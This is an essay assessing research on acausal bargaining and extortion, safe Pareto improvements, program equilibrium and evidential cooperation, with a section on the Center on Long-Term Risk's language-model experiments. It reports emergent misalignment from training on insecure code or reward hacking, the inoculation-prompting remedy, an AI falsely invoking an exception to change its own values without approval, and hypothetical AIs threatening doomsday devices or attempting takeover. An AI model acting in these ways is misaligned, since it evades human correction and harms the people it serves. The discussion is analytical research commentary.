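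After Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, it issued further requests for proposals. One on AI governance, with a deadline of 25 January 2026, was for projects that help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. That aim could include conflict between AI systems, but an abstract decision theory project would be an odd fit for a governance program.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on forecasting and sound reasoning looked closer to the Manifund team's interests. It was about using AI to help people reason in a more structured way, and the team had been building tools to improve how models reason about philosophy. But Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications in early February 2026. Later that month it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned.

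Schmidt Sciences offered larger sums, with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* invited research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI systems, and individual researchers could apply. Still, a program of this size is a poor match for a field whose best-documented recent project raised $80,050 and took months to start spending it.

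The way funders write these requests may also disadvantage acausal research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a description of fellowships with the funder's technical safety team, says that a fellow may write a section of a future request under a mentor's guidance. Writing one usually involves a long literature review and consulting many outside experts, which favors subjects with a large published literature and many specialists. Acausal research has few specialists, and CLR has left much of its work unpublished.

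An area's absence from a funder's list is therefore weak evidence that the funder considered and rejected it. The subject may never have come up, or the funder may handle it through another program, as Open Philanthropy did in 2019. The published grant lists of the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund don't show whether either fund rejected such work, because they leave out rejections, which applicants have little reason to publicize. Even a known rejection might reveal little about a funder's view of acausal research. The Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants that its scope and selection guidelines cover most of its reasons for rejecting proposals, so it could reject a good proposal simply for being outside the listed areas.

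## What the funded research produced

The most developed research from this small field is about bargaining between agents who can observe each other. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) ask whether people who send representatives to bargain for them can give instructions that leave everyone at least as well off as they would otherwise be, even if nobody can predict how the bargaining will go. Their answer, the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), is closely related to the older idea of surrogate goals.

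### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann, now one of the CLR Fund's managers, introduced surrogate goals in 2017 as a way to deflect threats. Suppose an AI runs a wildlife reserve, and its owner gives it a strong aversion to anyone smashing a certain pile of cheap plates. A blackmailer who would have threatened to poison the animals can now threaten to smash the plates instead. If the AI gives in equally often to both threats, and smashing the plates is slightly easier than poisoning the animals, the blackmailer should choose the plates. If the AI then refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the animals survive.

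This only works if the AI's responses to the two threats match. If it gave in less often over the plates, the blackmailer would go back to threatening the animals. If it gave in much more often, it would attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this match "concession equivalence", and allows the AI to be slightly more generous over the plates to compensate a blackmailer who isn't sure that the AI cares about the plates.

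### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each appoints a commission, led by Alice and Bob respectively, to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. A draft by Oesterheld and Conitzer gives these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

| Aliceland's choice (rows), Bobbesia's choice (columns) | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
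|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both raise one, and only the four outcomes in the top left matter. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and each loses 3.

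The countries could agree to share the desert, which would give each of them a payoff of 1. But if Aliceland is confident that Bobbesia will back down, it expects a payoff of 2 and will turn down the deal. Bobbesia may be equally confident that Aliceland will back down.

The SPI avoids this disagreement. Both countries tell their commissions not to raise an army and to decide only whether to demand the desert. They also write contracts that punish Alice and Bob for a clash as if it were a war:

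| Outcome without armies | Payoffs in the commissions' contracts | Payoffs to the countries |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob face the same incentives as before, so each should demand the desert exactly when they would have demanded it with an army. If they clash, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. The payoffs for every other outcome are unchanged.

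In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the chance of war is 1/16. Each country can then expect 0.75 by default or 1 with the new instructions. If Alice and Bob are more aggressive and each makes the demand half the time, the default is worth 0 and the new instructions are still worth 1. The new instructions are better in both cases, so the countries don't need to know how often Alice and Bob will make the demand.

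The contracts need the false payoffs. If they used the countries' real payoffs, both commissions would always demand the desert, because a clash would no longer harm either country. Each country would then get 1 every time, and a country that had expected the other to back down would refuse the arrangement.

In the formal definition, Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the new one, Π is the outcome the representatives reach, and *u* is the payoffs to the people they represent. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if it is certain that *u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) for every player. It is a strict SPI if at least one player also has a chance of doing better.

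To show that a new game meets this definition, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that:

- Representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
- Representatives play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale on which they measure each player's payoffs.

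Sometimes one side can create an SPI alone. In another example, one robot guards a shared resource because it expects a second robot to steal. If the second robot's owner commits it not to steal, the first can stop guarding. But the robots also have to agree on which of two projects to pursue, and the commitment could change who gets their way. The owner therefore also has to change the second robot's payoffs so that the choice of project looks the same as before. Such one-sided commitments matter for surrogate goals because a potential victim can't count on help from the blackmailer.

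The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, including the 2021 conference version. Oesterheld did some of the early work while employed at CLR, so CLR's donors paid for part of the idea's development and the NSF for much of the rest.

### Where the guarantee stops

The assumption about similar games is easy to doubt when the representatives are human. A general might hesitate to start a real war but not to risk a contractual penalty of the same size. Alice and Bob would then make more demands under the new instructions, which could change who gets the desert. The assumption is more plausible for software that simply maximizes the payoffs it receives.

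A country might also choose a different representative once it knows that war is impossible. Suppose Aliceland replaces Alice with someone who always demands the desert. Bob's contract still punishes a clash, so if he expects this demand he will refrain, and Bobbesia will get 0, less than the 0.75 it could expect before anyone proposed an SPI. The guarantee still formally holds, because it assumes that the same representatives play both games.

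As a remedy, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) proposes that each side make the same demands as if the other side had refused to take part. CLR is also considering a stricter rule, under which demands must match what an agent would have chosen had it known about the refusal in advance, but hasn't settled whether this is necessary. For example, an agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but only because it expected the other side to take part. If it would have demanded 50% had it known the other side would refuse, it satisfies the first rule but not the stricter one.

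Oesterheld has pointed out another gap. An SPI is better than the default instructions, but that doesn't show it is better than the countries' other options, such as ordering their commissions to demand the desert no matter what.

There can also be several SPIs. If the countries could also settle a clash by letting Aliceland peacefully take the whole desert, Aliceland would prefer that SPI and Bobbesia the original, so they would have to bargain over which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can accept whichever SPI the other proposes and will often still gain, since both prevent the war. This is reasonable if war is the main worry, but a country that always accepts the other's proposal will do badly on everything else at stake.

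The safety requirement also rules out some very good deals. Suppose two representatives are equally likely to reach an outcome worth 4 to the first player and 0 to the second, or the reverse. Each player expects 2, though an outcome worth 3 to each is available. No SPI can guarantee that outcome, because the player who would have received 4 would lose 1.

Acausal conflict poses a more basic difficulty. Aliceland and Bobbesia can read each other's instructions, and each instruction applies only if the other country has given a matching one. Agents in separate universes can't read each other's instructions, so they would have to predict whether they match, and a wrong prediction could leave one agent defenseless against the other.

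### Programs that read each other

Research on program equilibrium studies games in which each player submits a computer program, and the programs can read each other's code before they act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program.

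The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could secure if everyone else tried to hurt them. Oesterheld and Conitzer use his method to show that an SPI can be an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each program plays the new game if all the programs match and punishes any player whose program is different.

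The weakness of Tennenholtz's method is that two programs with one comma's difference will treat each other as enemies. A program could instead run the other one to see what it does, but if the other does the same, neither will ever finish. Oesterheld's 2019 paper *Robust Program Equilibrium* solves this with a small element of chance:

1. With a probability of, say, 5%, cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, simulate what the other program would do against this one.
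3. Do the same.

When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another simulation inside it. After an average of 20 rounds, one simulation cooperates immediately, and all the others copy it. The two programs always cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different styles.

A program that always defects gains little from the random cooperation. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone), its average payoff would be 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. The random cooperation lowers its opponent's average payoff by only 0.05.

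The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this paper as its own, and Emery Cooper was working on an extension of it in 2022. The paper's result is probably the closest published one to acausal cooperation, because each program acts on a model of the other. But each program has an exact copy of the other's code, which is far more than anyone could know about an agent in another universe.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) combines programs with SPIs. The programs make their usual demands and, if those conflict, "renegotiate" by proposing outcomes that are better for both sides. All three researchers were in CLR's conflict research group in 2022.

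For example, suppose two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but when the talks fail they try to take over without the device. The outcome is still terrible, but better for both than if the device had gone off.

DiGiovanni and his co-authors show that, under certain conditions, each agent would choose to renegotiate and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. This addresses much of what Oesterheld and Conitzer left open. But the proof requires that agents can't influence each other's commitments, that they can check exactly how another program would have responded to different opponents, and that they believe refusing to renegotiate won't get them a better deal.

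The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since found a problem in one of the paper's algorithms. The algorithm offers the other side a fallback outcome unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder. CLR thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but it hasn't confirmed that.

### Newer papers on SPIs

Several papers have since extended the theory. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) covers commitments that others can verify afterwards. In many negotiations, nobody can inspect the other side's instructions beforehand. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study how to infer that one game is a safe improvement on another. For instance, if we know how the outcomes of game A correspond to those of game B, and how B's correspond to those of game C, we can work out which outcomes of A and C correspond.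 A doctoral fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, funded Oesterheld's part of the work.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players pay each other. One of their examples is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives her 0 and the first driver 8. She never would, because swerving always gives her more.

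The outcome worth 8 units in total is still useful, because no other outcome is worth more than 6. The drivers begin with a symbolic version of the game, in which each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays her 3. The first driver ends up with 5 and the second with 3, instead of 5 and 1.

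If both drivers write "dare", they draw lots between crashing and swerving, with an average payoff of −2 each. Each payoff in the symbolic game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the drivers have no reason to play it differently from the original game. Some risk of a crash remains because they would both dare more often if the penalty for daring disappeared.

In another version, if both drivers write "dare", they swerve anyway and pay an outsider the value they would have lost in a crash. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. Without the option to concede, every outcome is worth 6 in total to the drivers except a crash, which is worth −18, so the payment is 24. An outsider who thinks each driver dares one time in six will pay up to 2/3 for the right. If the drivers receive that amount, their expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the same as if they had no conflict.

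To see how often such arrangements are possible, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games at each size from three to nine actions per player. Symbolic games with payments produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods. But payments also made it harder for the players to agree on which SPI to use, since they could argue over how to divide the gains. The experiment tests how general the mathematics is, not whether AI systems would use SPIs, and real disputes may look nothing like random games.

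### The argument for cooperating with distant agents

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) depends much more directly on acausal reasoning. The case Oesterheld made for it has four main premises:

- The universe contains very many agents who reason about these decisions roughly as we do, and some of them have different values.
- When we choose, we should count what our choice tells us about theirs.
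- Our choice tells us enough about agents with different values, and not only about those who share ours.
- We can work out what those agents want and help them at a reasonable cost to our own aims.

If all four are true, we should act partly on the values of distant agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this as maximizing a compromise between the values of many agents across the universe. It says the argument works with many decision theories besides evidential decision theory (EDT), but mostly not with causal decision theory (CDT).

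Whether helping is worthwhile depends heavily on the third premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent can give up 1 unit of what it values to produce 4 units of what others value, and that half of the distant agents share our values. If our choice is equally strong evidence about what both halves will do, helping brings our values 4 units for every unit lost. If it's only a quarter as strong as evidence about the agents who disagree with us, helping breaks even. At a tenth, helping brings 0.4 units for every unit lost, and we should keep our resources.

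Lukas Finnveden's guess of at least 10% would therefore not be enough by itself to justify this trade, although it would justify one that produced more than 10 units for each unit lost. A larger universe wouldn't change this, because doubling the number of agents in both halves doubles both the gains and the losses and leaves their ratio the same. It would raise the stakes, but whether cooperation is a good idea would still depend on the third premise.

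In 2022 Cooper was working on how to construct the compromise between different agents' values, and on what ECL implies for AI design. Daniel Kokotajlo had identified the questions that decide how much ECL should affect our decisions. These are the right topics for a donor who wants to know whether the argument for ECL has practical consequences.

### The 2020 research agenda

Jesse Clifton was the main author of CLR's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which argues in its preface that threats by powerful AI systems against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) called its list of research topics a menu for researchers to choose from and expected to cover only a small part of it.

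| Part of the agenda | Closest later work |
|---|---|
| Credible commitments | Program equilibrium; a grant to Sauerberg for SPIs based on cryptography |
| Peaceful bargaining | Surrogate goals, SPIs and renegotiation; a grant to Michael Wellman |
| Present-day AI methods | Grants to students of multi-agent learning; tests of cooperation in language models |
| Foundations of rational agency, including acausal reasoning | A grant to Arif Ahmed; research on ECL; an unpublished manual for overseers of AI systems |

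The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) cited acausal reasoning as a reason for Ahmed's grant, and Cooper's research on ECL continued in the same direction. Since then, acausal reasoning has mostly become a supporting topic in research on bargaining. CLR's later agenda on SPIs includes the question of how an AI's views on decision theory might affect its willingness to use them, but CLR considers this question less urgent or harder to make progress on, and hopes to delegate it to AI assistants.

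The bargaining section did much better. It had a clear mathematical problem, worked examples and an academic field, game theory, where the results could readily be published. ECL had few of these advantages.

### CLR's assessment of its own work

Publishing has long been a problem. At the end of 2019, EAF was satisfied with its internal drafts but admitted that it had written much less for publication, or even for sharing with peers, than planned. Its workshops went better. In May 2019 it brought together 21 researchers from organizations including DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, who on average thought attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing.

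The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) rated the 2022 progress of the group that covered ECL and decision theory as "moderate". Cooper and Kokotajlo had accumulated many unpublished ideas. CLR said it had been less successful than it would like at getting the research to its audience, although part of that audience was CLR's own staff.

The group's best-received work was Tristan Cook's model of whether a civilization from Earth would ever meet aliens. It attracted considerable discussion online, and S. Jay Olson, who studies extraterrestrial civilizations, cited it and called it "fascinating and complete". The model is about causal contact, so its reception doesn't show whether readers found the acausal work convincing.

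CLR thought its other group, which studied conflict between AI systems, had made significant progress. The group's series of posts on when technical work can reduce such conflict got little engagement on a forum that many AI safety researchers read, although some outside researchers had praised the drafts. CLR had shared less than half of the group's 2022 research with its intended readers.

### The move to experiments on language models

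The most noticed recent results from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) are about how language models acquire bad behavior. CLR collaborated on the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated situations. It also contributed to a paper showing that the same thing can happen when a model learns from examples of cheating to earn a reward. A further case study found that it can happen even when the training data shows no misaligned behavior.

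CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Researchers modify the training examples by adding an instruction that asks for the bad behavior. The model can then learn the behavior as a response to that instruction, which makes it less likely to misbehave when the instruction is absent.

OpenAI and Anthropic both did follow-up work on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting also works against the misalignment that comes from reward hacking. These results are evidence that CLR can do research that AI companies find useful, but they don't support its acausal research, because neither emergent misalignment nor inoculation prompting involves acausal reasoning.

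The CLR Fund's smaller grants shifted in the same direction. In May 2024 it paid Niels Warncke £3,200 for a project with CLR's staff, and by late 2025 he was leading CLR's experimental research. The fund's only grant in 2025 was for research on emergent misalignment.

### Where the grantees went

Kokotajlo, who received the fund's first grant for acausal research, left CLR for OpenAI because he was mostly forecasting AI progress and thought being inside an AI company would help that work. The grant helped support a productive researcher, but he moved away from acausal research.

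While the fund was supporting his master's degree, Johannes Treutlein was lead author on a 2021 paper about how AI systems can coordinate with partners they have never trained with. He later contributed to CLR's agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Miranda Zhang, who received $4,900 from the fund in 2022 to work out her career plans, also contributed to that agenda.

The grants to Oesterheld, DiGiovanni and Sauerberg look most successful when judged by publications, since all three later wrote papers on SPIs. They might have written these papers without the grants. Oesterheld was already publishing on the subject, and both the NSF and the Future of Life Institute were willing to fund him.

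### Who else uses the research

Few outsiders seem to have joined the field, judging by the earlier SPI papers listed in Sauerberg and Oesterheld. Only six people wrote those papers: Oesterheld, Conitzer, Sauerberg, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé. Five of the six have worked for CLR or received money from its fund, and Macroscopic Ventures helped set up the lab led by Conitzer. Referees at academic conferences and a journal have accepted some of the papers, which is good evidence that the mathematics is sound and interesting, but weaker evidence that other researchers find SPIs useful.

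The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Finnveden and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, both outside the organization, with significant input on its SPI agenda. It notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole agenda.

CLR plans to approach AI companies later. In 2025 it began drafting policies to propose to them, and its agenda describes an accessible "pitch" for their technical staff that CLR still had to write. The pitch would cite historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fight so that their armies don't have to, and examples of current models endorsing hasty commitments that make SPIs impossible. For now, CLR wants companies to keep the option of using SPIs open where that takes little effort, and isn't asking for demanding changes to how they train their models.

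A company could reasonably forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. But in one of CLR's examples, a war has killed everyone who could approve the change, so the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult a human. It thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment, but a safety team might disagree, because an AI with bad intentions could claim that the exception applied.

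## Is acausal extortion credible enough to justify the spending?

Research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) would be useful even if nobody ever made a threat across universes. Research on acausal extortion itself has no such fallback, so a donor needs some reason to think the threats could work. In the earlier example, one civilization torments animals unless its model of a second, unreachable civilization shows it putting up monuments. Four things have to be true before this policy produces a single monument:

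- The extortionist can model the target well enough to predict how it would respond.
- The target can model the extortionist well enough to work out that the threat exists and what would satisfy it.
- The target's choice makes a difference to whether the threat pays, because the extortionist's prediction depends on how the target really reasons.
- The extortionist would carry out the threat if the target refused.

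A target that knows little about an acausal extortionist never learns of the threat, and a target that knows a lot can tell whether the extortionist is bluffing. Unlike a kidnapper on the telephone, who can sometimes save himself trouble by bluffing, an acausal extortionist can't bluff a well-informed target.

### A toy model

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the extortionist gains 10 if the target yields, pays 4 to carry out the threat if it doesn't, and pays 1 to model the target in either case. If *p* is the chance that the target yields, the extortionist can expect

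10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) − 1 = 14*p* − 5

The extortionist gains 9 if the target yields and loses 5 if it refuses, so a threat has a positive expected payoff only if *p*, the probability that the target yields, is greater than 5/14, or about 36%. If the extortionist can tell that a target will refuse, it has no reason to make the threat, and the target loses nothing by refusing.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) uses similar reasoning to conclude that if an agent might face a blackmailer who can predict it, its builders should make it refuse blackmail. If a thief is about to steal an agent's source code, the agent would do well to pay for a chance to commit to refusing. Even causal decision theory supports this, because the commitment would cause the thief to leave the agent alone. An updateless agent would refuse without needing to commit beforehand.

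The policy also needs a definition of a threat. Suppose the monument builders already farm animals for food and would stop in exchange for monuments. That looks like a trade, and a target that cares about animals might want to accept. If the builders breed the animals only because someone far away might mind, it's extortion. One possible test is whether they would have bred the animals if nobody could respond, but a distant target would have to infer this from its own model of the builders.

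### How refusal can fail

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a theory under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including inside a predictor's model of it. An agent following this theory refuses blackmail, even from a predictor that sometimes makes mistakes. In their example, an agent that pays always loses $1,000, while one that refuses has an expected loss of $900, because it faces blackmail only 0.09% of the time but then suffers $1 million of damage.

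That margin is thin, because if the blackmailer wrongly targeted refusers 0.2% of the time, refusing would cost $2,000 on average, twice as much as paying. Refusing costs less only if the error rate is below the payment divided by the damage, which here is 0.1%. Astronomical suffering could easily be a million times worse than giving in to the threat, and the error rate would then have to be below one in a million for refusing to be the better choice.

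Functional decision theory is also hard to apply to distant extortionists. An agent using it needs to know which facts depend on its decision procedure, and *Functional Decision Theory* offers no general way to work this out from observation. The blackmail example specifies these dependencies, but an agent considering extortion from other universes would have to identify them itself.

Academic philosophers have also been reluctant to accept the theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee for a philosophy journal explains that he thinks the theory is wrong, and that he recommended major revisions to a paper on it, which the editors rejected. One natural objection is that if the predictor misjudges someone and blackmails them anyway, refusing means losing $1 million to save $1,000, even though refusal may have been the best policy beforehand.

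An extortionist might also commit to a threat without modelling the target, which saves it effort. It then gains on average if more than 4/14 of targets yield, or about 29%. If 30% yield, the extortionist gains an average of 0.2 and punishes the 70% who refuse. A civilization can't protect itself by refusing, because the extortionist never checked whether it would. Its refusal only helps protect everyone else, by helping to bring the share who yield below 29%.

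A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) might take her own refusal as evidence that many similar targets will refuse too. This reasoning also underlies evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and its weakness in both cases is that nobody knows how strongly the choices correlate.

Finally, some agents might enjoy carrying out the threat, or find it so cheap that they hardly care.

| Change to the toy model | The threat pays if the chance of yielding is above |
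|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| The extortionist commits without modelling the target | 29% |
| Carrying out the threat costs 0.1 instead of 4 | 11% |
| The extortionist gains 2 from carrying out the threat | Any chance, even zero |

Refusal can't deter a spiteful extortionist, but such an agent would be dangerous even without acausal reasoning. That danger is a better reason to fund the Center on Long-Term Risk's experiments on spiteful models than to fund research on decision theory.

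### Commitment races

An agent has reason to commit before looking because others may notice the commitment and adapt to it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" because they conform to whatever incentives others set up. If two of them play Chicken, each wants to be the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window.

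An agent moves second if it already knows about the other's commitment when it decides, regardless of which agent acts earlier in time. So each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the other, and both may commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying severely but have different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gotten. Suppose system A can take up to 5 units while system B still gets 10, and every further unit for A reduces B's share by 2. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, for a product of 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7, because either could have gotten 10 at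 most. If A follows the second rule and B the first, A asks for 6.7, B asks for 10, and each regards the other as a bully, so they can end up at war even though both only wanted what they thought was fair.

A policy of refusing threats is also a commitment, and a target that has made it might face an extortionist committed to carrying out its threats. In the toy model, the extortionist then loses 5 and the target suffers the full harm, unless they have also adopted a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) that substitutes something milder.

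Kokotajlo argues that even very intelligent agents may fail to foresee this problem, because the pressure to commit is strongest before they have finished thinking, when they may be less wise than they will be later. An AI system could also bind itself by altering its code, which people can't do. He wasn't certain that the problem was a big one and said he held his claims weakly, though in 2020 he thought it was among the most important things to think about.

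Updatelessness doesn't obviously help. It could prevent foolish commitments by letting an agent act on the policy a wiser version of itself would have chosen. But if two updateless agents each refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and each will still dare if it expects the other to swerve.

Another proposal, the April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, first argued that an agent can resist acausal influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim, arguing only that the method could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. There is still no agreed solution, and nobody has shown that advanced AI systems would fall into the trap.

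### The case against worrying

The best-known acausal threat comes from Roko, a LessWrong user who suggested in 2010 that a future AI might punish people who had known about existential risks but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them, since the prospect of punishment would make people give more. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an entry on LessWrong, users there broadly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which drew much more attention to it.

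In 2014 Yudkowsky argued that the threat didn't work because, once the AI exists, punishing anyone uses up resources and can't change the past. An AI with a non-causal decision theory might still have a reason to punish, but it would do better if people believed in the punishment and it never carried it out. To rule out such a bluff, a person would need to know very well how the AI reasons. He thought nobody on Earth knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to blackmail, even if they tried.

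This is a strong argument because it depends on the second condition, which people plainly fail to meet. Someone who imagines a vaguely menacing AI hasn't modelled any particular one. Her picture fits countless possible minds, some of which would punish her for doing what others demand. In the toy model, the extortionist also can't gain from the threat if modelling the target lowers its payoff by more than 10, even when the target is sure to yield. And one person has very little to offer a being in another universe.

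Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about the feasibility of acausal trade, gives a more ambitious reply in *Acausal normalcy*. He argues that people concentrate on the wrong kind of interaction. Stories about acausal trade usually involve two civilizations simulating each other simulating each other, and so on without end. Critch thinks that civilizations could reach agreements with much less computation by writing proofs about each other.

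He cites a result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the claim that two civilizations both keep some norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose we can prove that □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. In words, the civilizations will keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of their keeping it would be enough. Then:

1. If *x* is true, "□*x* → *x*" is true as well, by ordinary logic.
2. Anyone with a proof of *x* can therefore prove "□*x* → *x*", which gives □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
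3. Combining this with the supposition gives □*x* → *x*.
4. We have now proved "□*x* → *x*", so □(□*x* → *x*) holds.
5. By the supposition, *x* follows.

The proof doesn't require the civilizations to simulate each other, but they still need to know that its assumption is true of both of them, so it reduces the modelling they must do without eliminating it. This weakens one of the usual reassurances about acausal extortion, that it would take too much modelling, since an extortionist could reduce the work in the same way.

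Critch also argues that deals with a single partner are a poor use of effort. It would be better to work out what many civilizations broadly value, because all of them might then reward us. They could also agree on norms and refuse to deal with anyone who breaks them. He expects respect for boundaries to be a common norm, such as aliens getting our consent before visiting Earth. If such an agreement left our toy extortionist another 6 worse off, its threat would be worthwhile only if the chance of yielding were above 11/14, or 79%.

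*Acausal normalcy* still treats AI safety as a priority for the ordinary reasons, and gives acausal considerations only a modest role as a further push towards values such as nonviolence and honesty. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and obey acausal norms automatically, so he doesn't offer the norms as a solution to AI safety. He also thinks that no powerful information hazard about acausal trade survives careful reasoning. Several people had told him that the subject had harmed the mental health of people they knew, and he blames this on a fixation with the worst possible trades.

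### Replies to Critch

Wei Dai, the cryptographer who developed updateless decision theory, asked why distant civilizations would settle on norms when they might instead work out their ultimate values and merge them into one shared set of goals. Critch replied that merging needs boundaries too, because the parties have to choose a formula for combining their goals, and one of them might exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share.

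Dai's other point is harder to answer. If civilizations like ours usually lose control of their AI systems, most of the agents in Critch's acausal society could be unaligned AIs. Their shared norms are hard to guess and might not include respect for consent. Another commenter suspected that aggressive, expansionist agents would control most of the resources because they try hardest to get them.

A third objection was that humans have little to contribute, so distant agents have little reason to treat us well. A fourth, which Critch largely agreed with, was that the norms of a settled acausal society won't help while humanity is building its first very powerful AI systems.

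A reader of the EA Forum copy of *Acausal normalcy* had reached similar conclusions through ECL, and suggested that anyone who tries to exploit the norms automatically drops out of the group that benefits from them. This would discourage extortion if most agents cared about belonging to the group, but it wouldn't deter an extortionist that wants nothing from the other members.

Critch's account shows that extortion needn't be the normal form of acausal interaction, but he doesn't estimate how rare it would be. A rare threat could still matter to someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes.

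### Humans today and AI systems later

Dai agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work. The argument is that humans can't model the extortionist, so they can't receive its threat. Dai worries that this argument will no longer apply once advanced AI exists, whether or not it's aligned. An AI that could model distant minds in detail wouldn't be protected by ignorance, so it would need a good policy instead.

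Such a system might still be safe, because it might refuse all threats, and the extortionists might predict that and leave it alone. But the weakness of the threat against humans is very little evidence about whether this would happen, just as a child who can't read is safe from blackmail letters without knowing how to answer one.

Some evidence suggests that present models respond to the facts that matter for acausal reasoning. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* reports that models cooperate as readily with a stranger whose choices correlate with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. The study's method also predicts a model's behaviour in new situations from its behaviour in only five to ten others, accounting for about half of the variation on average. An extortionist in another universe couldn't run these tests, but AI systems that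 meet might run them on each other.

By contrast, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas they face only once. These were ordinary games, so the two findings are compatible. A model can defect against most opponents and still cooperate when it believes the other player's reasoning correlates with its own.

In *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, Chan (2025) studied how language models act in acausal interactions. A commenter replied that cooperating successfully in these interactions might require quite advanced abilities. A model that simply expects others to reason as it does may cooperate with one that then exploits it, and the commenter saw some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

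Training can also change a model's views by accident. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment like the one the Manifund team had planned, using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Oesterheld and Cooper gave advice.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. If both answers in a pair cooperated, each got 1, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. When 12 of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperating answer scores about 0.47 and each defecting answer scores 1.6. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though the model would do better if all its copies cooperated.

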